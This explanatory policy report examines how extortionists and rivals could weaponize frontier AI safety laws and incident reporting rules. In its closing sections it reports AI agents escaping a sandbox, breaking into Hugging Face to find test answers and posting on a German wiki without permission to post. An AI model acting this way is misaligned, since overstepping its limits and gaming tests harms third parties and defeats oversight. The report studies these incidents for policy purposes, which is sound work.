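# How adversaries could weaponize AI safety regulation and incident reporting rules

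## What AI safety rules require and who could abuse them

AI safety regulation requires companies building the most capable AI models to manage the risk of large-scale harm and to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Most of it is very new. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in 2025. New York and Illinois followed with laws based on the same template, and the European Union covers similar ground in its AI Act and an accompanying Code of Practice.

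Governments want these laws largely for the information they produce. Developers hold much of the technical evidence about their own models, and SB 53 makes them disclose some of it so that later policy can be based on evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents this as the statute's aim. But people with no interest in safety can also exploit a duty to disclose. They can threaten to report a company, file a false report, leak a true one when it suits them, or steal the regulator's copy.

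### Four kinds of rule

The most basic duty is incident reporting. Frontier developers must notify a public authority of certain events within a fixed time. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models above a compute threshold set in law, which in the United States is 10^26 arithmetic operations, including the original training and any later fine-tuning. SB 53 creates the reporting duty in California, and Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces the relevant section.

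Whistleblower protection stops an employer from punishing staff who report evidence of danger. SB 53 gives special protection to California-based staff who assess or manage risk, according to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for employees of AI companies. These employees can go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois has nearly the same provisions. New York's act has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

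Under audit and certification rules, an outsider checks what a company claims. Of the three states, only Illinois has such a rule. Starting in January 2028, a large developer there must hire an independent auditor every year, give that auditor access to its unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the findings. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) forbids the developer and auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and it bans payment that depends on the result. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) recounts that New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. The European Code is looser. Companies that sign it agree to bring in independent evaluators for new frontier models, except those similar to models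 already judged safe.

Liability rules determine who can penalize a developer and for what. In New York and Illinois, the agency that administers the law can act on its own, after a hearing, against a large developer that fails to file a required ownership statement; in Illinois the fine is $1,000 a day. In all three states, only the Attorney General can seek the large civil penalties, which run to $1 million and more. The grounds for those penalties include failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and departing from the company's own frontier AI framework, the document in which a large developer sets out how it handles catastrophic risk. Because the framework binds the company that wrote it, an accuser has a good deal of text in which to look for violations.

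The New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out a private right of action, which would let private persons sue over a breach of the statute. California's law has no such clause, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, and it lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover attorney's fees.

### The laws in December 2026

SB 53 is in force, but its implementation is unfinished. In November, Ziosi still listed triage, the initial sorting of incident reports into those to investigate, hold or close, among the design choices facing California. The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* became law on 27 March, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, and most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

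| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Enacted; effective 1 January 2027 | Enacted; effective 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | In force; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations and deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver |
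| What is reportable | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General; the state agency for ownership statements | Attorney General; the state agency for ownership statements | European Commission |
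| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can outsiders file? | Yes, through a state portal | Yes, through a mechanism the state must set up | Yes, through a mechanism the state must set up | Yes, through channels that developers must make known |
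| Text or guide | Counsel Stack; Kodama and Chen | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly | Kodama and Chen; Article 101 of the Act for fines |

The state penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. They apply only to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but face no civil penalty under these clauses if they don't. In Europe the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

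Some of these rules may change. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in July that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York statutes, and thought Illinois's was more vulnerable to a challenge because of its audit requirement.

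### What counts as an incident

The three states share one definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four events:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if death or bodily injury results (the weights are the numerical parameters that make a trained model what it is);
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
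- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around that developer's safeguards or oversight, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Under these laws, a risk is catastrophic if it is both material and foreseeable and if a frontier model could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

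This is a high bar. The theft of a model's weights does not meet it unless somebody is hurt. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, in the state's view, the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did not meet it either. Deception by a model is the only event on the list that a developer must report before any harm has occurred. It is also the hardest for outsiders to judge, because the evidence is in the developer's own logs and the outcome depends on the vague phrase "materially increased". Someone could easily make an allegation of this kind, and disproving it would take a long time.

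The EU defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that this definition requires harm to have happened and leaves out near misses, whereas California's covers some events before they hurt anyone.

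The European threshold for harm is far lower, since a single death is enough to require a report. The Code also gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen model weights. If a thief copied a model's weights and injured nobody, the developer would therefore have to report the theft to the EU but, under the definition above, not to California.

### California's open portal

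SB 53 requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to take reports from frontier developers and members of the public. Both groups can report critical safety incidents confidentially through a portal linked from the office's page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Developers also use the portal to submit periodic summaries of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

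The statute requires an incident report to include four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. It does not require the filer's name or a declaration that the contents are true, though the list is a minimum and Cal OES could ask for more. The office must review reports from developers, but it "may review" reports from the public, so it is free to ignore them. New York and Illinois have copied both the acceptance of public reports and the discretion over whether to review them.

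Reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 Cal OES must produce a yearly summary with anonymized, aggregated information. That confidentiality covers only the state's copy, and the reporting section does not prohibit members of the public from announcing that they have filed a report. Someone who wants to damage a company may find the announcement more useful than the report.

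A decent argument for letting outsiders report incidents is that developers do not see everything their models do once customers have them. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Those were failures in commercial services, very different from the catastrophes SB 53 covers, so the figure is only loosely relevant, but it suggests that automated monitoring misses a lot.

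The European system puts more of the work on companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, the Code requires signatories to give downstream developers, users and third parties clear channels for reporting incidents. Whistleblowers can also write directly to the European AI Office through an online tool.

### What makes a report abusive

Whether someone is abusing these rules depends on what they know and what they want. A report is vexatious if the person filing it intends to burden or harm its target and either knows the report is false or does not care whether it is true. A user who sincerely but wrongly reports that a chatbot has escaped its developer's control takes up some of the agency's time but is not abusing the rules. A competitor who reports a real incident is not abusing them either, even if they are glad to do it.

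A report filed out of hostility can still be accurate, because whether a model deceived its developer depends on what the model did, not on how the filer feels about the developer. Hostile filers are also often well informed. A fired engineer knows where the problems were, and a rival's researchers know how to read a safety report. A regulator that rejected every report motivated by a grudge would lose some of its best evidence.

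The whistleblower rules use versions of the reasonable belief test, which protects a reporter who had grounds to think a report true even if it proves wrong. Illinois protects an employee who goes to the authorities with "reasonable cause to believe" the allegation, and opens the internal channel to one who "believes in good faith" that the information shows a danger or a violation. The European Code uses the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe its veracity". None of these tests mentions motive, although "good faith" is vague enough that a company's lawyers might try to read motive into it. The provisions on public reporting contain no comparable test for members of the public.

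Compliance extortion means demanding money under threat of reporting the victim to a regulator or exposing it to fines. The demand is what makes this wrong, and the accusation behind it can be entirely accurate. An accurate accusation makes the threat stronger, because it will hold up in an investigation and the company can't refute it with its logs as it could a false one.

Suppose an intruder discovers that a developer knew of a critical safety incident and did not report it by the deadline. The public is better off if the intruder, though a criminal, reports this to the regulator than if the developer pays for the intruder's silence. The regulator should already have known about the incident, and a payment would keep it uninformed and give the developer a second secret to protect.

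A strategic leak is a release of inside information whose timing or selection serves the leaker's financial, competitive or political interest. Such leaks are harder to classify because every document may be genuine and the public may have good reason to see it. Any harm usually comes from what the leaker left out or from some people knowing the release date in advance.

### Who might do it

Criminals want money quickly. A reporting deadline helps them because it forces a company to make legal decisions while its engineers are still working out what happened. To exploit it, they need either information the company would rather keep from a regulator or a claim too alarming for the company to safely ignore.

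Rivals want to delay their competitors' releases and learn about their models. Few companies train models above the legal threshold, and delaying a competitor's release by a few weeks could be worth far more to one of them than any fine in the table. An investigation that ties up the competitor's safety staff might cause such a delay. A rival would also like to read the competitor's confidential risk assessments, which can reveal the capabilities of its unreleased models.

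Financial speculators want a price to move after they have placed their bets. They might profit from a false report that gets enough publicity, or from a true one if they know when it is coming. New York and Illinois both exclude a fall in share value from the definition of property damage, so if a rumor of a catastrophe wipes a billion dollars off a company's market value, that loss does not itself count as a catastrophe.

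Litigants and political actors want a record they can quote in a complaint, a hearing or a campaign. They cannot sue under the New York or Illinois acts, but both acts preserve remedies under other laws, and a document produced for one purpose may be used in a case about another. Much of what such people do is legitimate scrutiny. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said publicly that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group made the accusation openly, and anyone can check it. Even if it proves wrong, it falls outside the definition of abuse unless the group knew it was false or did not care whether it was true.

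Hostile states want secrets and can wait for them. They can exploit reporting rules without filing anything, because the reports that developers must send to governments may describe how safeguards failed and what models do inside the company. An intelligence service would rather collect those reports from one agency than from several well-defended firms. SB 53 requires Cal OES to limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. A state might also plant false reports to slow down or discredit a foreign developer.

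These groups overlap, since a criminal gang can sell what it steals to a government and a speculator can pay for a lawsuit. Distinguishing them is still useful because they require different defenses, such as screening public reports to catch false claims and securing stored files to prevent theft.

### The record so far

As of 5 December 2026, no publicly documented extortion case appears to have relied on an AI safety law. That is little reassurance, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the New York and Illinois duties have not begun, and a company that paid an extortionist would have strong reason to keep it secret.

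The case for concern therefore rests on precedents from other fields. The main ones are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which sets deadlines for reporting data breaches and heavy fines for violations; the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), under which online platforms take down material after a copyright complaint; and the disclosure rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Each lets an outsider put legal pressure on a company with little effort or expense.

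The comparison is imperfect because those laws apply to thousands or millions of businesses, many without a lawyer on staff, while the AI statutes apply to a small number of companies, and the ones exposed to state fines are rich. That probably makes mass, low-effort extortion less attractive under the AI statutes, but it does less to deter someone who wants a single large payment or the files.

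## Working out what an extortionist can gain from a reporting duty

The GDPR took effect in May 2018, and within a month criminals were using it in ransom demands. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s GDPR leveraged in new form of cyberattack dubbed a ‘ransomhack’* (2018) described thefts of customer data from medium-sized and large Bulgarian companies. The thieves threatened to publish the data unless the company paid $1,000 to $20,000. Publication would suggest that the company had failed to protect its customers, and the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

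A company that paid and kept quiet could face a further fine, because the GDPR requires companies to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours. Fines in Bulgaria have also been much smaller than the legal maximum. The largest so far is BGN 5.1 million (about €2.6 million), against a public body, the National Revenue Agency, according to the law firm CMS's guide *GDPR Enforcement in Bulgaria* (2026).

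### GDPR threats from Suncrypt to RansomedVC

Ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key, soon took up the idea. Most now also steal the files and threaten to publish them on a "leak site". In December 2019 the gang REvil wrote on a Russian hacker forum that companies unwilling to pay it would pay the government ten times as much, according to Akamai's *Ransomware Report 2025* (2025).

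Suncrypt put almost the same line in its ransom notes. Another gang, Grief, cited Article 33 of the GDPR, which imposes the duty to notify the regulator. NoEscape, which emerged in 2023, researched its targets and taunted a British technology company for once hosting a webinar about the GDPR. The security firm KELA collected these examples in *GDPR Gambit* (2023) and found no evidence that gangs were making extensive use of other countries' data protection laws.

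RansomedVC, a gang that appeared in August 2023, based its whole pitch to victims on the GDPR. It called its demands a "Digital Peace Tax" and set them at €50,000 to €200,000. Flashpoint's *The Emergence of Ransomed* (2023) suggested that the gang asked for less than the likely fine to make paying more attractive, and noted that the largest GDPR fine up to then was over €1 billion.

That fine is a poor benchmark because Ireland's regulator imposed it on Meta for transferring Europeans' data to the United States, not for a breach. The maximum fine for failing to report a breach is €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher, and the GDPR requires every fine to be proportionate. RansomedVC said it looked for companies with at least $5 million in annual revenue. A company of that size could expect a fine far below the maximum.

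It is also unclear how many of the gang's claimed victims were real. State Farm and TransUnion were on its list, but neither had reported a recent breach, according to The Record's *Pay our ransom instead of a GDPR fine*. Several other listed companies denied being hacked. Sony refused to pay and the gang published Sony's files, according to Resecurity's *'Ransomed.Vc' in the Spotlight* (2023), which also counted 16 Bulgarian victims among the 39 on the list.

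RansomedVC claimed that one company had paid part of its ransom and then all of it. Paciorek, an analyst at the Polish financial sector's security response team, recorded the gang's statements in *RANSOMED[.]VC*, but nobody else has confirmed them. In November 2023, the gang announced that it was closing because police might have arrested six of its affiliates, the partners who carry out a gang's attacks for a share of the money (The Record, *Ransomed.vc gang claims to shut down after six affiliates allegedly arrested*).

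### ALPHV's complaint against MeridianLink

The gang ALPHV, also called BlackCat, filed a complaint with the SEC against its victim MeridianLink, a listed US company that sells lending software to banks and credit unions. ALPHV said it had stolen files on 7 November 2023 without encrypting anything, and that MeridianLink noticed the same day. MeridianLink dated the incident to 10 November. According to *AlphV files an SEC complaint against MeridianLink for not disclosing a breach* (Dissent, 2023), which is based partly on messages from the attackers, someone from the company had tried to contact the gang, but no negotiation followed.

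On 15 November ALPHV named MeridianLink on its leak site and threatened to publish everything unless the company paid within 24 hours. It also posted a screenshot of a complaint it had submitted through the SEC's public tips page, along with the SEC's automated receipt. The complaint alleged "a significant breach compromising customer data and operational information". It accused MeridianLink of failing to disclose the breach within four business days under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce important events between regular reports.

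The accusation was legally wrong. Item 1.05 did not apply until 18 December 2023 (Debevoise, *Hackers Turned Whistleblowers*, 2023). Even if it had applied, the four business days for filing would have run from the company's decision that the incident was material (important to a reasonable investor), not from the attack or its discovery. A company may not unreasonably delay that decision, but if MeridianLink had discovered the incident on 10 November and judged it material that day, it would still have had until 16 November to file.

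MeridianLink confirmed the incident but said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its production platforms. The SEC declined to comment, according to The Record's *MeridianLink confirms cyberattack after ransomware gang claims to report company to SEC*. There appears to be no public record of a payment or of any SEC action on the complaint. Banking groups later cited the tactic when they petitioned the SEC to repeal the rule.

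The gang was never likely to receive a whistleblower award for reporting its own crime, because the SEC pays only natural persons who reveal their identity. Once it had filed, it could no longer offer to keep the matter from the SEC, so its remaining leverage over MeridianLink was the stolen data. Debevoise explains the filing as an attempt to increase the pressure on current and future victims. The next company threatened with a report to the SEC would have more reason to believe the threat.

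Filing also carries a risk for the gang. A security executive told The Record that it could draw the attention of US law enforcement. That may be partly why other gangs have mostly threatened to file without doing so.

### RansomHub, Anubis and AI-assisted searches

RansomHub, first detected in February 2024, made regulatory threats part of its standing instructions. According to Akamai, it told affiliates to report victims to data protection authorities and named the Chinese and Saudi privacy laws as well as the GDPR. Its infrastructure went offline in April 2025.

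Anubis offers the threat as a service. In February 2025 it advertised a program for criminals who already held stolen data and wanted help making money from it. The data had to be unpublished and no more than six months old. Anubis would study the files and write an "investigative article" about the victim on a hidden page. If the victim did not pay, Anubis would publish the article, then notify the victim's customers and the authorities. The original thief would keep 60% of any ransom, according to KELA's *Anubis* (2025).

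The authorities on Anubis's list include the UK Information Commissioner's Office, the US Department of Health and Human Services and the European Data Protection Board, according to Sophos' *Ransomware Groups Evolve Affiliate Models*. The board is an odd choice because it coordinates national regulators and does not investigate companies itself. Anubis is active enough to have accounted for 8% of the cases that Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to extortion, handled in early 2026 (Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026)).

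AI speeds up the search for violations in stolen files. A gang called TITAN says it has an AI tool that sorts stolen documents by confidentiality, picks out the most damaging ones and looks for signs of tax evasion. It says the tool then calculates the largest ransom the victim could pay, and can process up to 700 gigabytes in under an hour. In chats leaked from a hosting provider, members of another gang, The Gentlemen, discussed building a similar tool.

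Both accounts come from *ИИ-вымогатели* ("AI extortionists") (Samusenko, 2026), a Russian newspaper article based on research by the security company Positive Technologies. TITAN's figures come from its own advertising, and Positive Technologies used the article to recommend a product it sells for classifying company data. But the basic claim is plausible, since current models routinely sort and summarize documents.

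Frontier developers are more exposed to this kind of extortion than most companies, because a thief who stole a large developer's internal messages could use an AI model to search them for places where the company departed from its published framework. Nobody has publicly documented such a search, but it would take far less legal skill now than it did a few years ago.

### Threats, reports and payments

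The public record contains many threats to file reports with regulators but only one actual filing, by the ransomware group ALPHV. Secureworks researchers, writing for Sophos in 2025, knew of no other group that had filed. Others may have done so quietly, because an agency has little reason to announce a tip from a criminal. The number of threats is also somewhat uncertain. Akamai lists a gang called WereWolves among those that weaponize compliance, but it names only the laws that WereWolves is "likely to threaten".

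No public case shows that a victim paid because it feared a regulator. A victim who pays usually buys several things, such as a decryption key, silence and a promise to delete files, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the price. *Out of the Crypt*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, nevertheless argues that regulatory penalties are severe enough to compel payment. It describes the SEC and GDPR deadlines as a countdown clock for negotiations.

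If reporting duties were forcing companies to pay, payment rates should have risen as those duties multiplied, but they have fallen. In the second quarter of 2026, 19% of Coveware's clients paid, and only 15% did when the attacker had stolen data without encrypting it. Both are record lows, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), published by Coveware's parent company, Veeam. An earlier Veeam report shows the annual average falling over seven years from about 77% to 24% in 2025. These figures do not rule out the possibility that reporting duties slowed the decline.

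Coveware's cases are not a representative sample, and other measures are higher. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis put the payment rate for 2025 at 28.8%, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. In Sophos' survey *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of victims with encrypted data had paid. Those victims may have needed a key to resume work. A company facing only exposure needs no key, so the 15% figure is the closest comparison for compliance extortion.

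Extortion can bring in more money per case even when a smaller share of victims pay. The average payment in Coveware's cases rose 176% in one quarter to $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000 (Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026)). Multiplying the average payment by the payment rate gives roughly $357,000 per case, up from about $157,000 the quarter before. Coveware attributes the jump to a few very large payments and names a campaign against prominent law firms as a key cause. Those attackers threatened to publish clients' legal records, so the victims risked much more than a fine.

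### The most a victim would rationally pay

A company that receives a threat of exposure can refuse and keep quiet, report the matter itself, or pay. Five quantities are enough for a rough comparison:

- D is the cost to the company if the attacker exposes the matter, including fines, lawsuits, lost contracts and delayed releases.
- q is the chance that the attacker exposes it if the company refuses to pay.
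- C is the cost of reporting the matter first.
- s is the chance that the secret comes out even after the company pays.
- K is the extra penalty for having concealed it.

Refusing and keeping quiet costs qD on average, and reporting first costs C. Paying costs the ransom plus s(D + K), because the secret may still come out and the company will then also have to answer for the cover-up. It makes sense to pay only if the total is no more than the cheaper of the other two options. The most a rational victim would pay is therefore:

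**min(qD, C) − s(D + K)**

Suppose exposure would cost the company $10 million, the attacker is 80% likely to carry out the threat if refused, the secret has a 30% chance of coming out even after payment, and the penalty for concealment is $5 million. Refusing and keeping quiet costs $8 million on average. Paying leaves a 30% chance of losing $15 million, an expected loss of $4.5 million on top of the ransom. A company that never considers reporting the matter itself would therefore pay a ransom of up to $3.5 million.

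Now suppose that reporting first would cost $3 million. That is less than the $4.5 million risk that remains after payment, so the ceiling falls to minus $1.5 million and any ransom is a bad deal. In this example, a ransom can be worth paying only if reporting would cost more than $4.5 million.

Victims tend to underestimate s. When police took over the systems of the gang LockBit in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had already paid (OCCRP's *International Operation Targets Notorious LockBit Ransomware Group*). In June 2026 a gang called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. After a reported payment to have the data deleted, a second group had samples of it and made new demands. Veeam says no payment has ever produced verifiable deletion. In the example, paying would be irrational if s were above about 53%, even for a company that refused to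 consider reporting.

The 30% chance is only an illustration, and the other inputs are just as uncertain. The attacker does not know which consequences the company fears, and the company may not know what the attacker has. If it works as advertised, TITAN's tool uses the victim's own files to estimate the most the victim would pay.

### How a missed deadline restores the leverage

The example assumes that the company can still report on time. If it has missed the deadline, exposure will reveal the lateness as well as the incident, which raises D. Voluntary reporting will also reveal the lateness, which raises C. Only the rise in C helps the extortionist, because it makes voluntary reporting a worse alternative to paying.

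Suppose lateness adds $4 million to both costs, raising exposure to $14 million and reporting to $7 million. The expected cost of the risk that remains after payment rises to 30% of $19 million, or $5.7 million. That is $1.3 million less than the cost of reporting, so the company would rationally pay up to that amount for silence that was worth nothing to it before the deadline passed.

If the regulator waives the lateness penalty for companies that come forward, C goes back to $3 million while D stays at $14 million. The ceiling drops to minus $2.7 million, lower than it was before the deadline.

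| Situation (all amounts in $ millions) | D | C | Cheaper alternative to paying | Risk left after paying | Most a victim would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company ignores self-reporting | 10 | n/a | 8.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Company can report on time | 10 | 3 | 3.0 | 4.5 | Nothing (−1.5) |
| Deadline missed, full penalty | 14 | 7 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Deadline missed, penalty waived for self-reports | 14 | 3 | 3.0 | 5.7 | Nothing (−2.7) |

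This is the case for leniency toward late self-reports. Waiving the whole lateness penalty would give companies less reason to report on time, so the regulator would learn of incidents later. But the waiver can be partial. In the example, forgiving about a third of the penalty is enough to make paying any ransom irrational, and the company still pays the rest of the penalty.

Leniency also has to remain available after a company is threatened. If a company lost its claim to a reduced penalty as soon as somebody tried to extort it, it would face the full penalty just when the extortionist most wanted it to. A regulator could reduce the penalty further for companies that report before any threat, so that they don't wait for one.

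The fines in the state AI laws are probably too small to create this trap on their own. In the example, late reporting has to add more than about $2.1 million in costs before a ransom becomes worth paying, and California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The European maximum is much higher, at 3% of turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. Lawsuits, lost customers and a delayed release could also add to the cost, and a regulator's leniency would not remove them.

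### Why real victims may pay more

The formula treats exposure as a single event that the company can preempt by reporting. That assumption fails after a theft, because reporting to a regulator does not stop the thief from publishing the company's model weights or its customers' conversations.

Suppose publication of the stolen files would cost the company another $6 million whether or not it had reported. Paying would cut the chance of that loss from 80% to 30%, which is worth $3 million. Adding this to the minus $1.5 million for timely reporting puts the ceiling on the ransom at $1.5 million. So even if lenient reporting rules remove the regulatory part of the threat, a ransom can still be worth paying. Only better security or holding less sensitive data reduces the threat of publication.

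The prospect of repeat demands at first reduces what an extortionist can get. The ceiling applies to the total the company will ever pay, so a victim that expects another demand should offer less or nothing. Akamai reports that some RansomHub affiliates went back to organizations that attackers had already compromised and used the stolen data for further gain.

Once a company has paid, however, its position gets worse because it has to hide the cover-up as well as the incident. In the example, exposure would cost it $15 million and confession $8 million, so it would rationally pay up to another $3.5 million, even though the first payment was a mistake at any price. A heavy penalty for concealment deters companies from paying the first time, but gives those that have paid more reason to pay again. Leniency for companies that confess to having paid would reduce that pressure, but it would also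 weaken the deterrent.

The formula also treats the company as a single rational actor, but a few frightened people make the decision. An executive who missed a deadline may lose their job or face prosecution if the matter comes out, as Uber's former security chief did over a concealed breach. Silence can be worth far more to that executive than the company's ceiling, and the shareholders pay the ransom. Coveware finds that first-time victims are strongly prone to loss aversion, the tendency to give more weight to a loss than to an equal gain. Employees may also fear for their physical safety. Unit 42 describes a group that makes false emergency calls about a victim's employees to bring the police to their location.

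Some payments are illegal even when they would save the company money. The US Treasury has sanctioned individual LockBit affiliates, and a company that pays a sanctioned person can face penalties even if it did not know who was behind the demand. The risk of penalties adds to the cost of paying, but a company negotiating with an anonymous gang under a 24-hour deadline may be unable to estimate by how much.

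## Choosing what must be reported and how soon

A company is easiest to extort after it has missed a reporting deadline, so the wording of the reporting duty matters as well as the size of the fine. Rule-writers have to decide which events companies must report, when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts and whether to publish the reports. The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents into Hugging Face shows how hard it is to define a reportable event.

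### The Hugging Face intrusion

For an internal test of its models' hacking ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only way out was through an internal service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

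Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days after Hugging Face had stopped it, and disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

### Applying the state definition

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the three states' shared definition of a critical safety incident to these facts. The intrusion injured nobody, which rules out three of the four events in the definition. The fourth, deception by a model, has three elements, all of which must be present.

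To meet this criterion, a model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. But they may have just been using every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their actions.

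The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment and did not plan for an attack on a real company. KQED, however, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The last element, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy. A model that can hack a company without supervision could contribute to a catastrophe, but so could most improvements in capability. This intrusion caused limited financial damage, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

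In September, Mission Local reported the state's view that the hack fell short of the reporting threshold, citing Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES. OpenAI had to decide whether to report before it could know this view. If the 15-day reporting period started no later than OpenAI's announcement, the deadline would have fallen by 5 August.

### What an unclear duty is worth to an extortionist

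When the law is unclear about whether an event must be reported, a company that stays silent on its lawyers' honest advice can't be sure that its silence was lawful. An extortionist can then threaten it with a violation that may not exist. If the law plainly covers the event, the company knows it has to report, and it has no violation to hide if it does so on time. A threat to tell the regulator is also empty if the law plainly excludes the event.

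The threat of a penalty can make a ransom worth paying even if the penalty is unlikely. In the earlier ransom example, the hypothetical company would pay only if late reporting added more than about $2.1 million in expected costs. SB 53 originally had a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. If a regulator would impose that maximum, paying would become worthwhile once the company believed there was more than about a 21% chance that it had broken the law.

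Amendments cut the maximum penalty to $1 million, which is too low to have this effect. They also restricted some categories of incident to those that result in harm, which made the categories clearer but means the state learns of fewer incidents. European fines are large enough that an unclear trigger matters a good deal.

Rule-writers can reduce the problem without perfecting the definition. They can make it safe to report a doubtful case. The European Commission's reporting template, for example, makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They can also reduce the penalty for a company that reasonably misread the trigger and kept a record of its reasoning, but some companies would write the record to justify a decision they had already made.

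### The European trigger and the German website

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU's AI Office, though lawyers and analysts disagree on whether it had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the intrusion reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) are less sure, because the intrusion caused no death, injury, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding.

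Another incident, from May, came to light in September. Thousands of OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages on a wiki for German-speaking programmers, apparently to exchange tips about the program they were running under. The site was DSEwiki, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The agents had permission to read it but not to post, and they found a way around the restriction.

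Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Reports to EU After Rogue AI Agents Hijack German Website* (2026) took the report to be about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident") said that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the one on the wiki. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report.

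Euractiv also found that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third case, in which independent researchers accused its agents of trying to exploit a flaw in RubyGems, a software registry. OpenAI said it could not confirm the accusation. Euractiv suggested the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

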